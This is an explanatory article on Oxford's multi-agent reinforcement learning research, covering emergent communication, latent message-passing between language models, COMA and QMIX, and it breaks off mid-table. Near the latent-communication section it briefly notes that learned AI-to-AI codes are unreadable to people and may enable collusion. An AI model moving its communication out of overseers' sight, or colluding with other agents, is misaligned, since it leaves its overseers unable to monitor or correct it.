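# Multi-agent reinforcement learning and cooperative AI research at the University of Oxford

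## Who did this work at Oxford, and what problem were they trying to solve?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of AI systems that learn by trial and reward while other learners act in the same environment. The learners may form a team, like a fleet of delivery robots, or have goals that partly conflict, like cars from rival manufacturers at a junction. From about 2016, researchers at the University of Oxford published a series of methods that combined multi-agent reinforcement learning with deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Oxford also had an older tradition of studying interacting agents with logic and game theory.

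Michael Wooldridge leads the older school. According to his departmental page, *Michael Wooldridge*, he joined Oxford's Department of Computer Science on 1 June 2012, after twelve years as a professor at Liverpool. He founded AgentLink, a European research network on agent-based computing, in 1997. He uses "agent" to mean a computer that can act on its own on behalf of a user or owner, and he asks how such agents could cooperate, coordinate and negotiate. The University of Oxford's *Professor Michael Wooldridge* lists his tools as logic, computational complexity and game theory. Work in this style typically starts from a description of what each agent wants and can do, and derives what the group could end up doing.

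Shimon Whiteson joined the same department in 2015, after eight years at the University of Amsterdam, according to his lab, the Whiteson Research Lab (WhiRL). He studies reinforcement learning, and the lab's research page lists multi-agent work, in which several learners interact, as one of five main topics. Another is meta-learning, which means learning how to learn new tasks quickly.

Jakob Foerster was Whiteson's doctoral student. In his thesis, *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), he credits a walk in the Alps in 2015 with his choice of topic. He then worked at Facebook AI Research in California. According to the University of Oxford's *Jakob Foerster*, he returned to Oxford in the autumn of 2021, this time in the Department of Engineering Science, where he founded the Foerster Lab for AI Research (FLAIR). WhiRL and FLAIR therefore share a lineage, and Wooldridge's school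 is somewhat separate. Foerster's list of publications, which tails off in 2022, includes many papers with Whiteson and none with Wooldridge.

The years of the papers below are those of the conferences at which they appeared.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Wooldridge moves from Liverpool to Oxford |
| 2015 | Whiteson moves from Amsterdam to Oxford |
| 2016 | Foerster, Whiteson and colleagues publish methods by which agents learn to communicate |
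| 2018 | COMA and QMIX, two methods for training a team on one shared reward, appear; so does LOLA, a method for influencing how other agents learn, which came out of work at OpenAI |
| 2019 | The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge gives the field a common test |
| 2020 | Foerster and colleagues at Facebook AI Research publish Other-Play, on cooperating with an unfamiliar partner |
| 2021 | Foerster returns to Oxford and goes on to build FLAIR |
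| 2026 | WhiRL and FLAIR join three other groups in a new national laboratory, BOLD |

Foerster's thesis gives two reasons to study many learners together. The first is practical. As learning systems spread, they interact, and rules that look sensible for each can go badly wrong in combination. His examples are second-hand books on Amazon whose prices soared and the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010. The second reason is more speculative. Human intelligence developed among other humans, so agents that have to reason about other agents may acquire some of the same abilities. The methods do not depend on this second idea.

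### One robot learning alone

The thesis introduces reinforcement learning with a cleaning robot in a living room. In a simplified version of that example, the robot has five actions: it can move one tile in any of four directions or vacuum the tile it is on. The robot is the *agent*, the system that observes an environment and chooses actions in it. At each step it gets an observation, such as a camera image, and a *reward*, a number the designer has assigned to events. Here the reward is 1 for removing a patch of dirt and 0 for anything else. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. The agent doesn't know in advance how the room works or what earns a reward, so it has to find out by acting.

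Rewards normally count for less the later they come. A discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, and the agent tries to maximize the expected sum of these discounted rewards. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the only dirt in the room is on the tile to the robot's right. If the robot moves right and then vacuums, the reward comes after one step of delay and is worth 0.9. If it moves left first, it needs two more steps to reach the dirt, and the reward is worth $0.9^3 = 0.729$. These numbers are the *Q-values* of "right" and "left". A Q-value is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from taking a given action in a given situation, assuming here that it acts as well as possible afterwards.

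Q-learning, one of the two families of methods that the Oxford groups built on, uses the fact that the best possible Q-values obey an equation:

$$Q^*(s,u) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{u'} Q^*(s',u') \,\right]$$

The value of action $u$ in state $s$ is the expected immediate reward $r$ plus the discounted value of the best action $u'$ in the next state $s'$. For the robot, moving left gives no immediate reward, and the best action from the tile on the left has a value of 0.81, so moving left has a value of $0.9 \times 0.81 = 0.729$.

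Any interesting task has far too many situations for a table of these values, so a neural network estimates them. Training compares the two sides of the equation. If the network's estimate for the action "right" is 0.5 and the right-hand side is 0.9, the estimate is 0.4 too low, and a *gradient step* slightly changes each of the network's parameters to reduce the squared error. The network learns through many thousands of these steps, using experience that the agent has stored and samples at random. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one because otherwise it might never find a better one.

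Policy-gradient methods, the other family, adjust the policy directly. The network outputs a probability for each action, and a gradient step makes an action more probable in proportion to the reward that followed it. These updates are noisy because bad luck may follow a good action. In the Leiden University survey *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022) call the resulting variance the main limitation of the approach. A common remedy is to train a second network, the *critic*, to estimate how much reward to expect. The policy (the *actor*) is then adjusted according to how much better or worse an action turned out than that estimate.

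A real robot also sees only part of its surroundings, which is called *partial observation*. If its camera covers one room, it gets the same picture whether the next room is dirty or the whole flat is clean, although the two cases require different actions. The usual approach is to let the policy depend on the whole history of observations and actions, which a recurrent neural network (one that carries an internal memory from step to step) learns to condense.

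### Why a second robot makes it harder

If another learning robot is added to the flat, and both robots receive a reward of 1 for each patch that either removes, the simplest approach is to let each run its own Q-learning as if it were alone. Foerster calls this naive learning. A *naive learner* improves its own reward while treating the other agents as a fixed part of the environment.

But the other agent is learning too. Suppose robot A has learned to head for the kitchen because robot B usually does the hall. As B improves, it starts going to the kitchen too, and A's trip there now adds nothing, even though the kitchen and A's observations of it haven't changed. A's best policy has changed because B's policy changed, and when A adjusts, B's best policy will change in turn. Wong and colleagues describe this as a moving-target problem; the technical term is *nonstationarity*. Most single-agent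 methods assume that the environment keeps the same rules over time, so their guarantees don't hold here. The stored experience used to stabilize Q-learning also becomes unreliable, because old episodes record how things went with a partner that no longer behaves that way.

One could avoid this by treating the robots as a single agent, with one controller that picks all their actions together. Two robots with five actions each have 25 joint actions, but eight robots have $5^8 = 390,625$, and the controller needs a value or a probability for each of these in every situation. It would also need all eight robots' observations whenever it acts, which is often impossible. If each robot chooses for itself, the eight policies together handle only 40 action probabilities at a time. But because the robots then choose independently, it is difficult for them to discover a plan that works only if they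 all carry out their parts at once.

A shared reward also makes it hard to work out how much each agent contributed to it, a problem called *credit assignment*. Suppose A vacuums a patch, for 1 point, just as B knocks over a flower pot, for a penalty of 2. Both robots receive −1, so a gradient step will make A slightly less likely to vacuum again, even though vacuuming earned a point. With two robots, these errors may average out over enough episodes, but as the number of agents grows, less of the variation in the reward depends on any one agent's actions.

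Foerster writes, however, that naive learning works surprisingly well in a number of settings, and he uses it throughout the thesis as the benchmark to beat. It's a fair benchmark that takes little compute, so a more elaborate method has to show that its added complexity improves results.

Most of the Oxford methods get their advantage from *centralised training with decentralised execution*. While the agents train, usually in a simulator, they may share any information, including their observations, their actions and even the full state of the simulated world. Afterwards each agent acts on its own observations alone. A critic is well suited to using the shared information because the agents need the critic only during training. Whether the arrangement is reasonable depends on who owns the agents. A company that trains its own fleet of robots can easily pool their data, but it can't do that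 with a rival's fleet or with human drivers. Wong and colleagues complain that many computational studies in the field rest on unrealistic assumptions, and the assumption that agents can share information during training is worth checking in each study that relies on it.

A related practice is *self-play*, which means training an agent with copies of itself or with partners trained alongside it. In team tasks, the agents often share one set of network parameters, which saves computation and lets each agent learn from the experience of all of them.

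### Shared rewards and separate ones

So far the two robots have had the same goal. In his thesis, Foerster calls a game *cooperative* if all agents receive the same reward in every situation, and *zero-sum* if their rewards always add up to zero, so that one side's gain is the other's loss. Games in between are *general-sum*, meaning that the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The robots would be in a general-sum game if they belonged to different cleaning firms, each firm was paid for every patch its robot cleaned, and each robot could block the other's way.

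When agents have separate rewards, no single score measures the outcome. The standard reference point from game theory is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Following an equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee a good result, because other players may be following a different equilibrium. When two robots meet in a narrow corridor, both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. A robot that has learned to keep left will collide with one that has learned to keep right, even though both want to get past. Some equilibria are also worse than others, and a group can get stuck in a poor one because no member gains by changing strategy on its own. In two-player zero-sum games, however, a player who follows its part of any equilibrium is guaranteed at least the equilibrium payoff, whatever the opponent does.

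The prisoner's dilemma is the usual example of an equilibrium that is bad for everybody in it. Each of two players either cooperates or defects, without knowing the other's choice. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, used the following payoffs, with player 1's first in each pair:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | (−1, −1) | (−3, 0) |
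| **Player 1 defects** | (0, −3) | (−2, −2) |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets −2 by defecting and −3 by cooperating. Player 1 does better by defecting in both cases, and the same is true for player 2, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Each player then gets −2, although both would prefer the −1 they would get if they both cooperated.

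When the game is repeated, a player can base its behaviour on what the other did earlier. If the game goes on without end and the players care enough about the future, it has infinitely many Nash equilibria. Permanent defection is still one of them, and gives each player −2 per round. Another is for both to play *tit-for-tat*, a strategy that the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Two tit-for-tat players always cooperate, and each gets −1 per round.

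Self-interested players do better by cooperating with a tit-for-tat player if the discount factor $\gamma$ is above one half. A player who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gets 0 instead of −1 in that round, and −3 instead of −1 in the next. The gain is 1 now and the loss is 2 one round later, so defecting is not worthwhile if $2\gamma > 1$. Defecting forever has the same threshold. Foerster and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.96 in their experiments, well above one half, so self-interested players could sustain cooperation.

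Game theorists commonly assume that a game's equilibria are known or can be computed, but a learning agent has to find a policy by acting, and may settle in whichever equilibrium its gradient steps lead to. Foerster and colleagues found that independent learners that start from random policies mostly learn to defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

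## Can agents learn to communicate without being given a language?

Two cleaning robots would waste fewer trips if the one in the kitchen could tell the other that the kitchen was already clean. Researchers on *emergent communication* give agents a channel whose signals have no meaning yet and see whether they develop a code through training, without an engineer designing one for them. Earlier researchers had tried this on small tasks, using tables of Q-values or evolutionary search. At Oxford, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) used deep networks in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, on tasks that included raw images.

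### One room, one light

Their main example adapts a well-known riddle. A warden keeps a group of prisoners in separate cells. Each day he picks one at random, possibly one he has picked before, and takes him to a room that contains only a light with a switch. The prisoner sees whether the light is on and may change it. He may also announce that every prisoner has now been in the room. They all go free if he is right and die if he is wrong. The prisoners can agree on a plan beforehand, but after that they can communicate only through the light.

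The riddle has 100 prisoners, but Foerster and colleagues used three or four, with a limit of six or ten days. The team scored 1 for a correct announcement, −1 for a wrong one, and 0 for silence. The light is a one-bit message from each day's visitor to the next.

Three prisoners can solve the riddle using the light's single bit. The first visitor leaves the light off. When a second prisoner first enters, he finds it off, so he knows that only one other prisoner has been there, and he turns it on. When the third first enters, he finds it on, so he knows that both of the others have been there, and he makes the announcement. Returning prisoners leave the light alone. Foerster and colleagues examined 1,000 episodes played by a trained team and found an optimal strategy that used the light in this way, to distinguish one earlier visitor from two.

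The plan is simple to state but hard to find by trial and error, because the prisoners have to learn to send and read the signal at the same time. A prisoner who turns the light on at the right moment gains nothing unless a later visitor interprets it correctly. If that visitor misreads it and announces too early, the team loses a point, and the first prisoner becomes less likely to use the signal again. The number of policies to search is also huge. In the version with four prisoners, each prisoner has $4^{88,572}$ possible policies.

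### Learning from reward, or from the listener

*Reinforced inter-agent learning* (RIAL) treats sending a message as an action. Each agent's recurrent network outputs a Q-value for every ordinary action and every possible message. The agent usually takes the highest-valued option from each set, and it learns to make both choices from the team's reward. The researchers disabled experience replay, which reuses stored past experience for training, because each agent's partners change their behaviour as they learn.

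*Differentiable inter-agent learning* (DIAL) replaces the message, during training only, with a direct connection between the two networks. The speaker's network outputs a real number, and that number becomes an input to the listener's network. The listener then acts and computes the error in its Q-value, as in ordinary Q-learning. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, works out how a small change in each number inside a network would change the error. The incoming message is one of those numbers, so the calculation can continue through the channel into the speaker's parameters $\theta$:

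$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{m}} \cdot \frac{\partial \hat{m}}{\partial m} \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $L$ is the listener's squared error, $m$ is the number the speaker produced, and $\hat{m}$ is the number the listener received. A DIAL speaker learns in which direction to change its message to reduce the listener's error, whereas a RIAL speaker learns only what reward followed the message it sent.

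A small example in the paper's appendix shows why this matters. Agent 1 sees a random bit and sends a message. Agent 2 sees another random bit and picks one of two actions. The reward is +1 or −1, depending on whether the sum of the two bits and the action's number is even or odd. Until agent 2 uses the message, each message is followed by +1 and −1 equally often. RIAL's estimates for both messages therefore stay at zero, and agent 1 has no basis for choosing between them. DIAL's gradient also depends on what agent 2 saw and did, so the +1 and −1 cases don't cancel out.

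DIAL relies heavily on centralised training, since whoever trains the speaker needs access to the inside of the listener's network.

### How a noisy number becomes a bit

The light has only two positions, so a team that trained with real numbers has to manage with bits afterwards. Foerster and colleagues put a small unit between speaker and listener that works differently in the two phases:

$$\text{training: } \hat{m} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(m+\varepsilon)}} \qquad\qquad \text{use: } \hat{m} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } m > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

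The term $\varepsilon$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the logistic function squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

Most of the experiments use $\sigma = 2$. If the speaker outputs 0.5, noise of one standard deviation in either direction turns this into −1.5 or 2.5, and the listener receives 0.18 or 0.92, so it can't tell much from the message. If the speaker outputs 8 instead, the same noise gives 6 or 10, and the listener receives 0.998 or a value even closer to 1. An unreliable message increases the listener's error, so the gradient pushes the speaker's outputs away from zero, towards large positive or negative numbers. By the end of training the messages are close to 0 or 1, so applying the threshold changes them little.

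Without noise, a speaker can encode several meanings in one number, such as 0.2 for one and 0.4 for another, and the threshold then erases the difference. In the switch riddle, the speaker's outputs stayed clustered in the middle without noise and split into two groups with it. The amount of noise needed depends on how much the team could gain by encoding extra meanings this way. In a digit-guessing game with weak noise ($\sigma = 0.5$), a team limited to one bit kept about 0.7 of its training reward once the messages became discrete, while a team with four bits, enough for the task, lost none.

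Foerster and colleagues suggest that these results offer a perspective on why human language became discrete. The evidence for this is weak, because they added the noise to make the messages discrete.

The unit also has a practical weakness because listeners learn, early in training, to interpret intermediate values that they will never receive in use. Vanneste, Vanneste and colleagues (2023), in *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning*, tested a fix at the University of Antwerp. Their version adds noise and applies the threshold from the start, so listeners always receive bits, but it uses the gradient of the smooth function during backpropagation. It was the only method they compared that didn't fail in any of their environments.

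### What the experiments found

With three prisoners, RIAL and DIAL both reached an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes, though DIAL reached it faster. Both did much better than agents with no communication channel. Both methods also learned faster when the agents shared one network instead of each training its own. The shared network receives the agent's number as an input, so the agents can still behave differently.

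In the four-prisoner version of the task, DIAL with a shared network did best, while RIAL with separate networks did no better than agents that couldn't communicate. DIAL with separate networks performed about as well as RIAL with a shared one, so sharing parameters seems to have mattered roughly as much as the gradient in this task. That makes sense if the main difficulty is getting several networks to settle on the same code.

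The other two tasks used pictures of handwritten digits. In the first, each of two agents saw a red or green digit, sent one bit and chose between two actions. The payoff depended on the colour and parity (odd or even) of the partner's digit, with parity counting twice as much. One bit can't carry both facts, so the agents had to agree on which to send. RIAL drifted between poor codes, and DIAL did substantially better.

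In the second game, each agent had to name the digit its partner saw. The agents exchanged one bit per step over five steps, but the last bit arrived too late to use. Four usable bits give 16 combinations, enough for ten digits, but only if the agents remember the bits in order and agree on what they mean. The reward came only at the end. RIAL failed to learn the game, while DIAL with a shared network found an optimal code that gave each digit its own sequence of bits.

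These are good results on small problems. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) points out that the early methods, including DIAL and RIAL, were tested only on fully cooperative tasks with few agents.

### A field forms, and a later Oxford method

In December 2017 the machine-learning conference NIPS, now called NeurIPS, hosted its first workshop on emergent communication. The organisers wrote that research on the subject had flourished for two years thanks to deep reinforcement learning, but was largely disconnected from other fields and from the work of earlier decades. They invited linguists, game theorists and cognitive scientists. NeurIPS's *Afternoon Panel discussion* (2017) lists Brian Skyrms, a philosopher who studies how signals acquire meaning. A second workshop followed in 2018.

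Much of the later research changed one of DIAL's assumptions. DIAL's agents have a channel that always works, and they know where it is. *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2023), from Foerster's and Whiteson's groups at Oxford, removed both conditions. ("Cheap talk" is the game theorists' term for messages that don't directly affect payoffs.) In the paper's maze, a receiver has to leave through one of two exits, and only a sender in another room knows which is correct. The sender can pass on a hint only when both agents are in working phone booths. The reward is 1 for the right exit and −0.5 for the wrong one, so guessing earns 0.25 on average.

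An untrained sender has no reason to walk to a booth, since a message brings no reward until the receiver understands it. Lo and colleagues therefore added a bonus to the reward:

$$R' = R + \beta\, I(A^1, O^2)$$

The term $I(A^1, O^2)$ is the *mutual information* between the sender's action and the receiver's observation, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Hinting outside the booths doesn't change what the receiver sees, so it adds nothing to the bonus. During this first stage, the agents use a learning rule that keeps them from attaching meanings to the hints. They then learn a code using DIAL.

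The sender learned to reach the booth in the fewest possible steps, and after the switch to DIAL the team scored well above guessing. Five standard methods never scored above 0.25, and neither did the new method without the mutual-information bonus or without DIAL. The comparison slightly favours the new method, because the standard methods had no incentive to look for a booth. Agents given a plain bonus for standing in a booth also found it. Mutual information clearly helped when agents had to choose between booths. Agents with the plain bonus kept using a nearby booth that dropped messages, while agents with the mutual-information bonus walked on to a reliable one. Calculating the mutual-information bonus requires access to the simulator.

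### Are the messages doing anything?

A pattern in agents' messages doesn't prove that they communicate. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues made this point in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019), using experiments at Facebook AI Research. They distinguished *positive signalling*, where a message depends on what the sender sees or does, from *positive listening*, where a message changes what the receiver does.

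The researchers trained pairs of agents on simple games with random payoffs, in which the players' interests partly conflicted. Each agent could send a message before acting. The messages carried information about the sender's next move, even when the receiver could not have used it. In the smallest games, the mutual information between message and move was 0.202 with normal messaging and 0.198 when the researchers repeated the training with every message replaced by a random one before it arrived. The mutual information therefore did not show that the agents were announcing their plans to each other.

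This happened because each agent's actions and messages came from the same hidden layers, so whatever distinguished the actions also distinguished the messages. When actions and messages had separate networks, the figure fell to 0.028.

To test whether agents listen to messages, Lowe and colleagues proposed measuring the *causal influence of communication*, which is how much the receiver's action probabilities change when the message changes and everything else stays fixed. In 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest, this measure was within 2% of the value it takes when messages have no effect. They also warned against testing for listening by switching off the channel in a trained team. Neural networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs, so performance may drop only because the receiver was never trained on blank messages.

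DIAL's main results hold up fairly well against this criticism. Lowe and colleagues accept as sufficient evidence of communication that agents earn a higher reward with a channel than the same agents earn without one, and the 2016 experiments included that comparison. But a clear table matching each digit to its bits would not have been enough by itself. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020), a survey of the field, reports several cases of agents that seemed to communicate but had settled on degenerate strategies.

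### Codes that outsiders can't read

In the switch riddle, "off" could just as well mean two earlier visitors and "on" one, and a second training run may settle on that version. Both teams play perfectly on their own. But suppose a prisoner from the second team joins the first, enters the room for the first time on day three and finds the light off. He may conclude that both of the others have been there and announce it. If one of them in fact came twice, the newcomer's announcement kills everybody.

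Foerster made this criticism of his own early work in a 2023 interview on the podcast TalkRL, where he called learned protocols "quite arbitrary" and said that they break down when an agent meets a new partner. He had studied emergent communication because he thought it might lead to general intelligence, but he conceded that training language models on human text had turned out to be a faster route. His later work on the card game Hanabi includes a method that stops agents from forming private conventions.

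The codes also lack much of what makes human language useful, such as the ability to combine known words to say new things. Agents don't need that ability to give each of ten digits a four-bit label. Foerster and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that this problem remained unsolved. Satwik Kottur claimed in the title of a talk at the 2017 workshop that natural language does not emerge "naturally" between agents in dialogue, according to NeurIPS's *Contributed Talks 2*.

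One reply is that many devices never need to communicate with unfamiliar partners. In the same interview, Foerster argued that learning a code from scratch still makes sense where communication takes a lot of resources or is noisy, and it isn't obvious what information the devices should exchange. Devices shipped with the same network have no compatibility problem until only some of them are updated. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) instead trains agents for unfamiliar partners, randomly changing the channel to discourage them from relying on arbitrary details. In 2023, Foerster preferred to start with language models, which already share a human language, and let new protocols develop from there.

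### Language models that exchange internal states

In most systems of several language models, the models communicate in text. One model turns its internal state into words, and the next has to turn the words back into an internal state, a procedure that *Beyond tokens* (2026) calls a "language bottleneck". Since 2025, some researchers have tried *latent communication*, in which the second model directly receives the numbers that make up the first model's internal state.

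*Language Model Networks* (2025) is probably the work most similar to DIAL. Its models pass vectors to one another, and the training error comes only from the final output, so nobody has to specify what the messages should look like. As in DIAL, the error flows back through the messages, but it comes from ordinary text prediction rather than a reward.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Communicate*, cite the 2016 paper when they describe discrete messages as a barrier to training. Their agents take turns adding to a shared key-value cache, the store of intermediate results that a language model keeps for text it has already processed. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, their method raised the accuracy of the small open model Qwen3-8B from 50.0% to 76.7%. The set has only 30 problems, so this is a gain of eight problems. On a set of elementary science questions,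 the method only tied with a system whose channel needed no training. In their theory, the error flows back through every agent, but in the training procedure they describe, the earlier agents fill the cache without gradient updates and only an add-on to the last agent changes. The procedure therefore trains the receiving agent more than the sending agents, which is nearly the reverse of DIAL's contribution.

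Other methods have less in common with DIAL. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed formula to convert one model's internal states into inputs for another, so no code emerges. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), the agents learn an encoder and a decoder, and each agent has private information, as in the switch riddle. But each message consists of four vectors of 128 numbers and never becomes discrete. DIAL used continuous messages temporarily to help agents learn a one-bit code, whereas these systems keep using them and start from models that have already learned a great deal from human text.

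The drawback is that people can't read the messages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls emergent codes between language models typically undesirable for this reason. Foerster warned in 2023 that obscure exchanges between AI systems could become a safety problem, and later work on collusion raises the same concern.

It's also harder to tell whether such messages matter. In the switch riddle, no prisoner can succeed reliably without the light, but a language model that receives a message about a mathematics problem has often seen the problem too. In *J-Comm* (2026), for example, the sender and receiver both get the task, so any improvement may come from extra computation rather than the message.

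Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, adapted the tests of Lowe and colleagues to this problem. They replaced the message about the current question with one that the same sender had produced for a different question. Unlike a blank message, this replacement looks normal to the receiver. They applied the test to LatentMAS, a system that passes on cached states without training the channel. On a set of harder mathematics problems, the messages raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-4B by 15 percentage points, but 8.33 of those points remained when the message concerned the wrong question. On easier problems, receiving any message of this kind lowered accuracy by 6.17 points and the relevant content raised it by 5.17, for an overall loss of 1 point. With the larger Qwen3-8B, both of these effects changed sign, although that test used only 60 questions.

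## How can a team learn when it receives only one shared reward?

Agents that can exchange messages still have to learn from the team's reward, which doesn't show who earned it. In the earlier example, robot A vacuumed a patch for 1 point while robot B knocked over a flower pot for a penalty of 2, and both received −1. Engineers can sometimes design a separate reward for each agent, but Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that such rewards are often unavailable in team tasks and often fail to encourage an agent to sacrifice for the team. Their method, COMA, keeps the single reward and estimates how much each agent's action contributed to it. QMIX, from the same Oxford lab a year later, instead computes the team's Q-value from separate values for each agent.

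### COMA: comparing an action with its alternatives

COMA builds on an older idea, *difference rewards*, which *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces to work by Wolpert and Tumer in 2001. Each agent's reward is the team's reward minus what the team would have received if that agent had done something else:

$$D^a = r(s,\mathbf{u}) - r\big(s,(\mathbf{u}^{-a}, c^a)\big)$$

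Here $s$ is the state, $\mathbf{u}$ is the joint action of all agents, $\mathbf{u}^{-a}$ is the actions of all agents except $a$, and $c^a$ is a default action for agent $a$. Suppose the default is to wait. If A had waited, the team would have received −2, so A's difference reward is −1 − (−2) = 1. If B had waited, the team would have received 1, so B's difference reward is −1 − 1 = −2.

Finding out what would have happened is difficult because it usually takes an extra simulator run for each agent, and somebody has to choose a sensible default action. The researchers tested COMA on battles in the video game StarCraft, which they could not reset to a chosen moment and replay.

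COMA therefore trains a critic to estimate the team's future reward for any joint action, given that the agents follow their current policies afterwards. It also replaces the default action with an average over everything the agent might have done:

$$A^a = Q(s,\mathbf{u}) - b^a, \qquad \text{where} \quad b^a = \sum_{v} \pi^a(v \mid \tau^a)\, Q\big(s,(\mathbf{u}^{-a}, v)\big)$$

The term $Q(s,\mathbf{u})$ is the critic's estimate for the actions the team took. The average $b^a$ weights the critic's estimate for each action $v$ available to agent $a$ by the probability $\pi^a$ that the agent would choose it after its history $\tau^a$, with the other agents' actions held fixed. Subtracting $b^a$ from $Q(s,\mathbf{u})$ gives the *counterfactual advantage* $A^a$. A gradient step makes the agent's chosen action more probable if $A^a$ is positive and less probable if it is negative.

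Suppose the episode ends after the flower-pot accident and the critic's estimates are correct. If A vacuums half the time in this situation and otherwise waits, its average is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−2) = −1.5. Its advantage is −1 − (−1.5) = 0.5, so A becomes more likely to vacuum even though the team lost a point. If B knocks over the pot one time in ten and otherwise waits, its average is 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8. Its advantage is −1 − 0.8 = −1.8, so B becomes less likely to knock over the pot again.

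Subtracting the average doesn't change the direction in which training pushes the policy, on average over many episodes. The subtracted number, $b^a$, depends on the other agents' actions but not on the action that agent $a$ happened to take. Its expected contribution to the gradient is therefore

$$\sum_{v} b^a\,\nabla \pi^a(v \mid \tau^a) = b^a\,\nabla 1 = 0,$$

because the agent's action probabilities always add up to 1. What changes is the noise. Agent $a$ no longer gets credit or blame for rewards that would have come whatever it did.

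COMA's critic takes the other agents' actions as input and has one output for each of agent $a$'s own actions, so a cleaning robot with five actions needs only five outputs. A single pass through the network then gives all the values in the sum. A critic with one output for every joint action would be as unwieldy as a single controller for the whole team.

To test the formula, Foerster and colleagues trained a version that subtracted the estimated value of the whole situation, which doesn't separate one agent's contribution from another's. COMA did better in all four of their StarCraft scenarios. They also proved that, under the same assumptions as for a single agent with a critic, COMA converges to a locally optimal policy, though that policy can still be far from the best one.

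COMA needs a lot of experience because it learns only from what its current policies have just produced. In *QMIX*, Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) also argued that a fully centralised critic becomes impractical with more than a handful of agents. Foerster and colleagues had found that exploration, rather than the critic, limited the size of their teams, but they too expected centralised critics to be harder to train with many agents.

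### Adding up the agents' values

Q-learning can reuse stored experience, but a team that uses it has to find the best of a huge number of joint actions whenever it acts. Training requires the same search for the next state, because the Q-learning target includes the value of the best joint action there.

*Value factorisation* avoids both searches by building the team's joint Q-value, $Q_{tot}$, out of separate values, one for each agent. The simplest version is the value decomposition network, or VDN, which adds them up:

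$$Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau},\mathbf{u}) = \sum_{a=1}^{n} Q_a(\tau^a,u^a)$$

Each agent's value $Q_a$ depends only on its own history and action, and is used to rank that agent's actions. It doesn't forecast anything on its own, because training compares only the sum of these values with the team's reward. The sum is highest when every term is highest, so each agent can pick its own best action without consulting the others. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) reported much better performance with this method than with independent learners or a single controller for the whole team.

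But a sum can't represent most kinds of teamwork. If one agent adds 4 to the total by switching from action A to action B, the switch must add 4 whatever the other agents do.

### QMIX: a total that never falls when a part rises

Rashid and colleagues saw that agents can choose separately under a much weaker condition than additivity. QMIX combines the agents' values in a neural network, the *mixing network*, whose output may be any function of them that satisfies

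$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_a} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } a.$$

This *monotonicity condition* means that the team's value can't fall if one agent's value rises and the others stay the same. VDN meets the condition too, since each of its derivatives is 1.

The condition is enough because, from any joint action, each agent in turn can switch to the action with its own highest value without lowering $Q_{tot}$. When agent 1 switches, $Q_1$ rises or stays the same and the other agents' values don't change, so $Q_{tot}$ can't fall. The same is true for each agent that follows. Once every agent is taking its own best action, $Q_{tot}$ is at least as high as it was at the start. Since the start could have been any joint action, no joint action has a higher $Q_{tot}$ than this one. Eight robots with five actions each can therefore find a best joint action by looking at only 40 values.

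The condition holds because the mixing network's weights are never negative. Other small networks, called *hypernetworks*, produce these weights from the full state of the simulated world, so the weights can change with the situation. Taking absolute values removes any minus signs. For example, a simplified mixing network might give a weight of 2 to a robot beside the last dirty patch and 0.1 to a robot that is charging. When $Q_{tot}$ is wrong, the gradient reaches each robot's value in proportion to its weight, so the correction to the first robot's value is twenty times as strong. QMIX handles credit assignment this way, without explicitly computing each robot's contribution.

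Rashid and colleagues used hypernetworks so that the state can affect $Q_{tot}$ in any way and only the agents' values have to satisfy the condition. If they had fed the state into the mixing network alongside the agents' values, $Q_{tot}$ could never have fallen when a feature of the state rose, even though more dirt or more opponents need not be good for the team.

The mixing network and hypernetworks are needed only during training. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the longer version of the paper, compares the mixing network to a manager that coordinates learning. The agents only need to send it their values and receive gradients back, so the method could also work where communication is limited during training.

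### A game that separates the two methods

Rashid and colleagues designed a two-step game to show what the additive method misses. In the first step, agent 1 alone chooses which of two games the pair plays in the second step. In the first game, every joint action gives a reward of 7. In the second, the pair gets 8 if both choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. The best plan is for agent 1 to pick the second game and for both agents to play B.

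The researchers trained both methods on random actions for 5,000 episodes, so that neither could fail for lack of exploration. They learned these values for the second game:

| Joint action | Payoff | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
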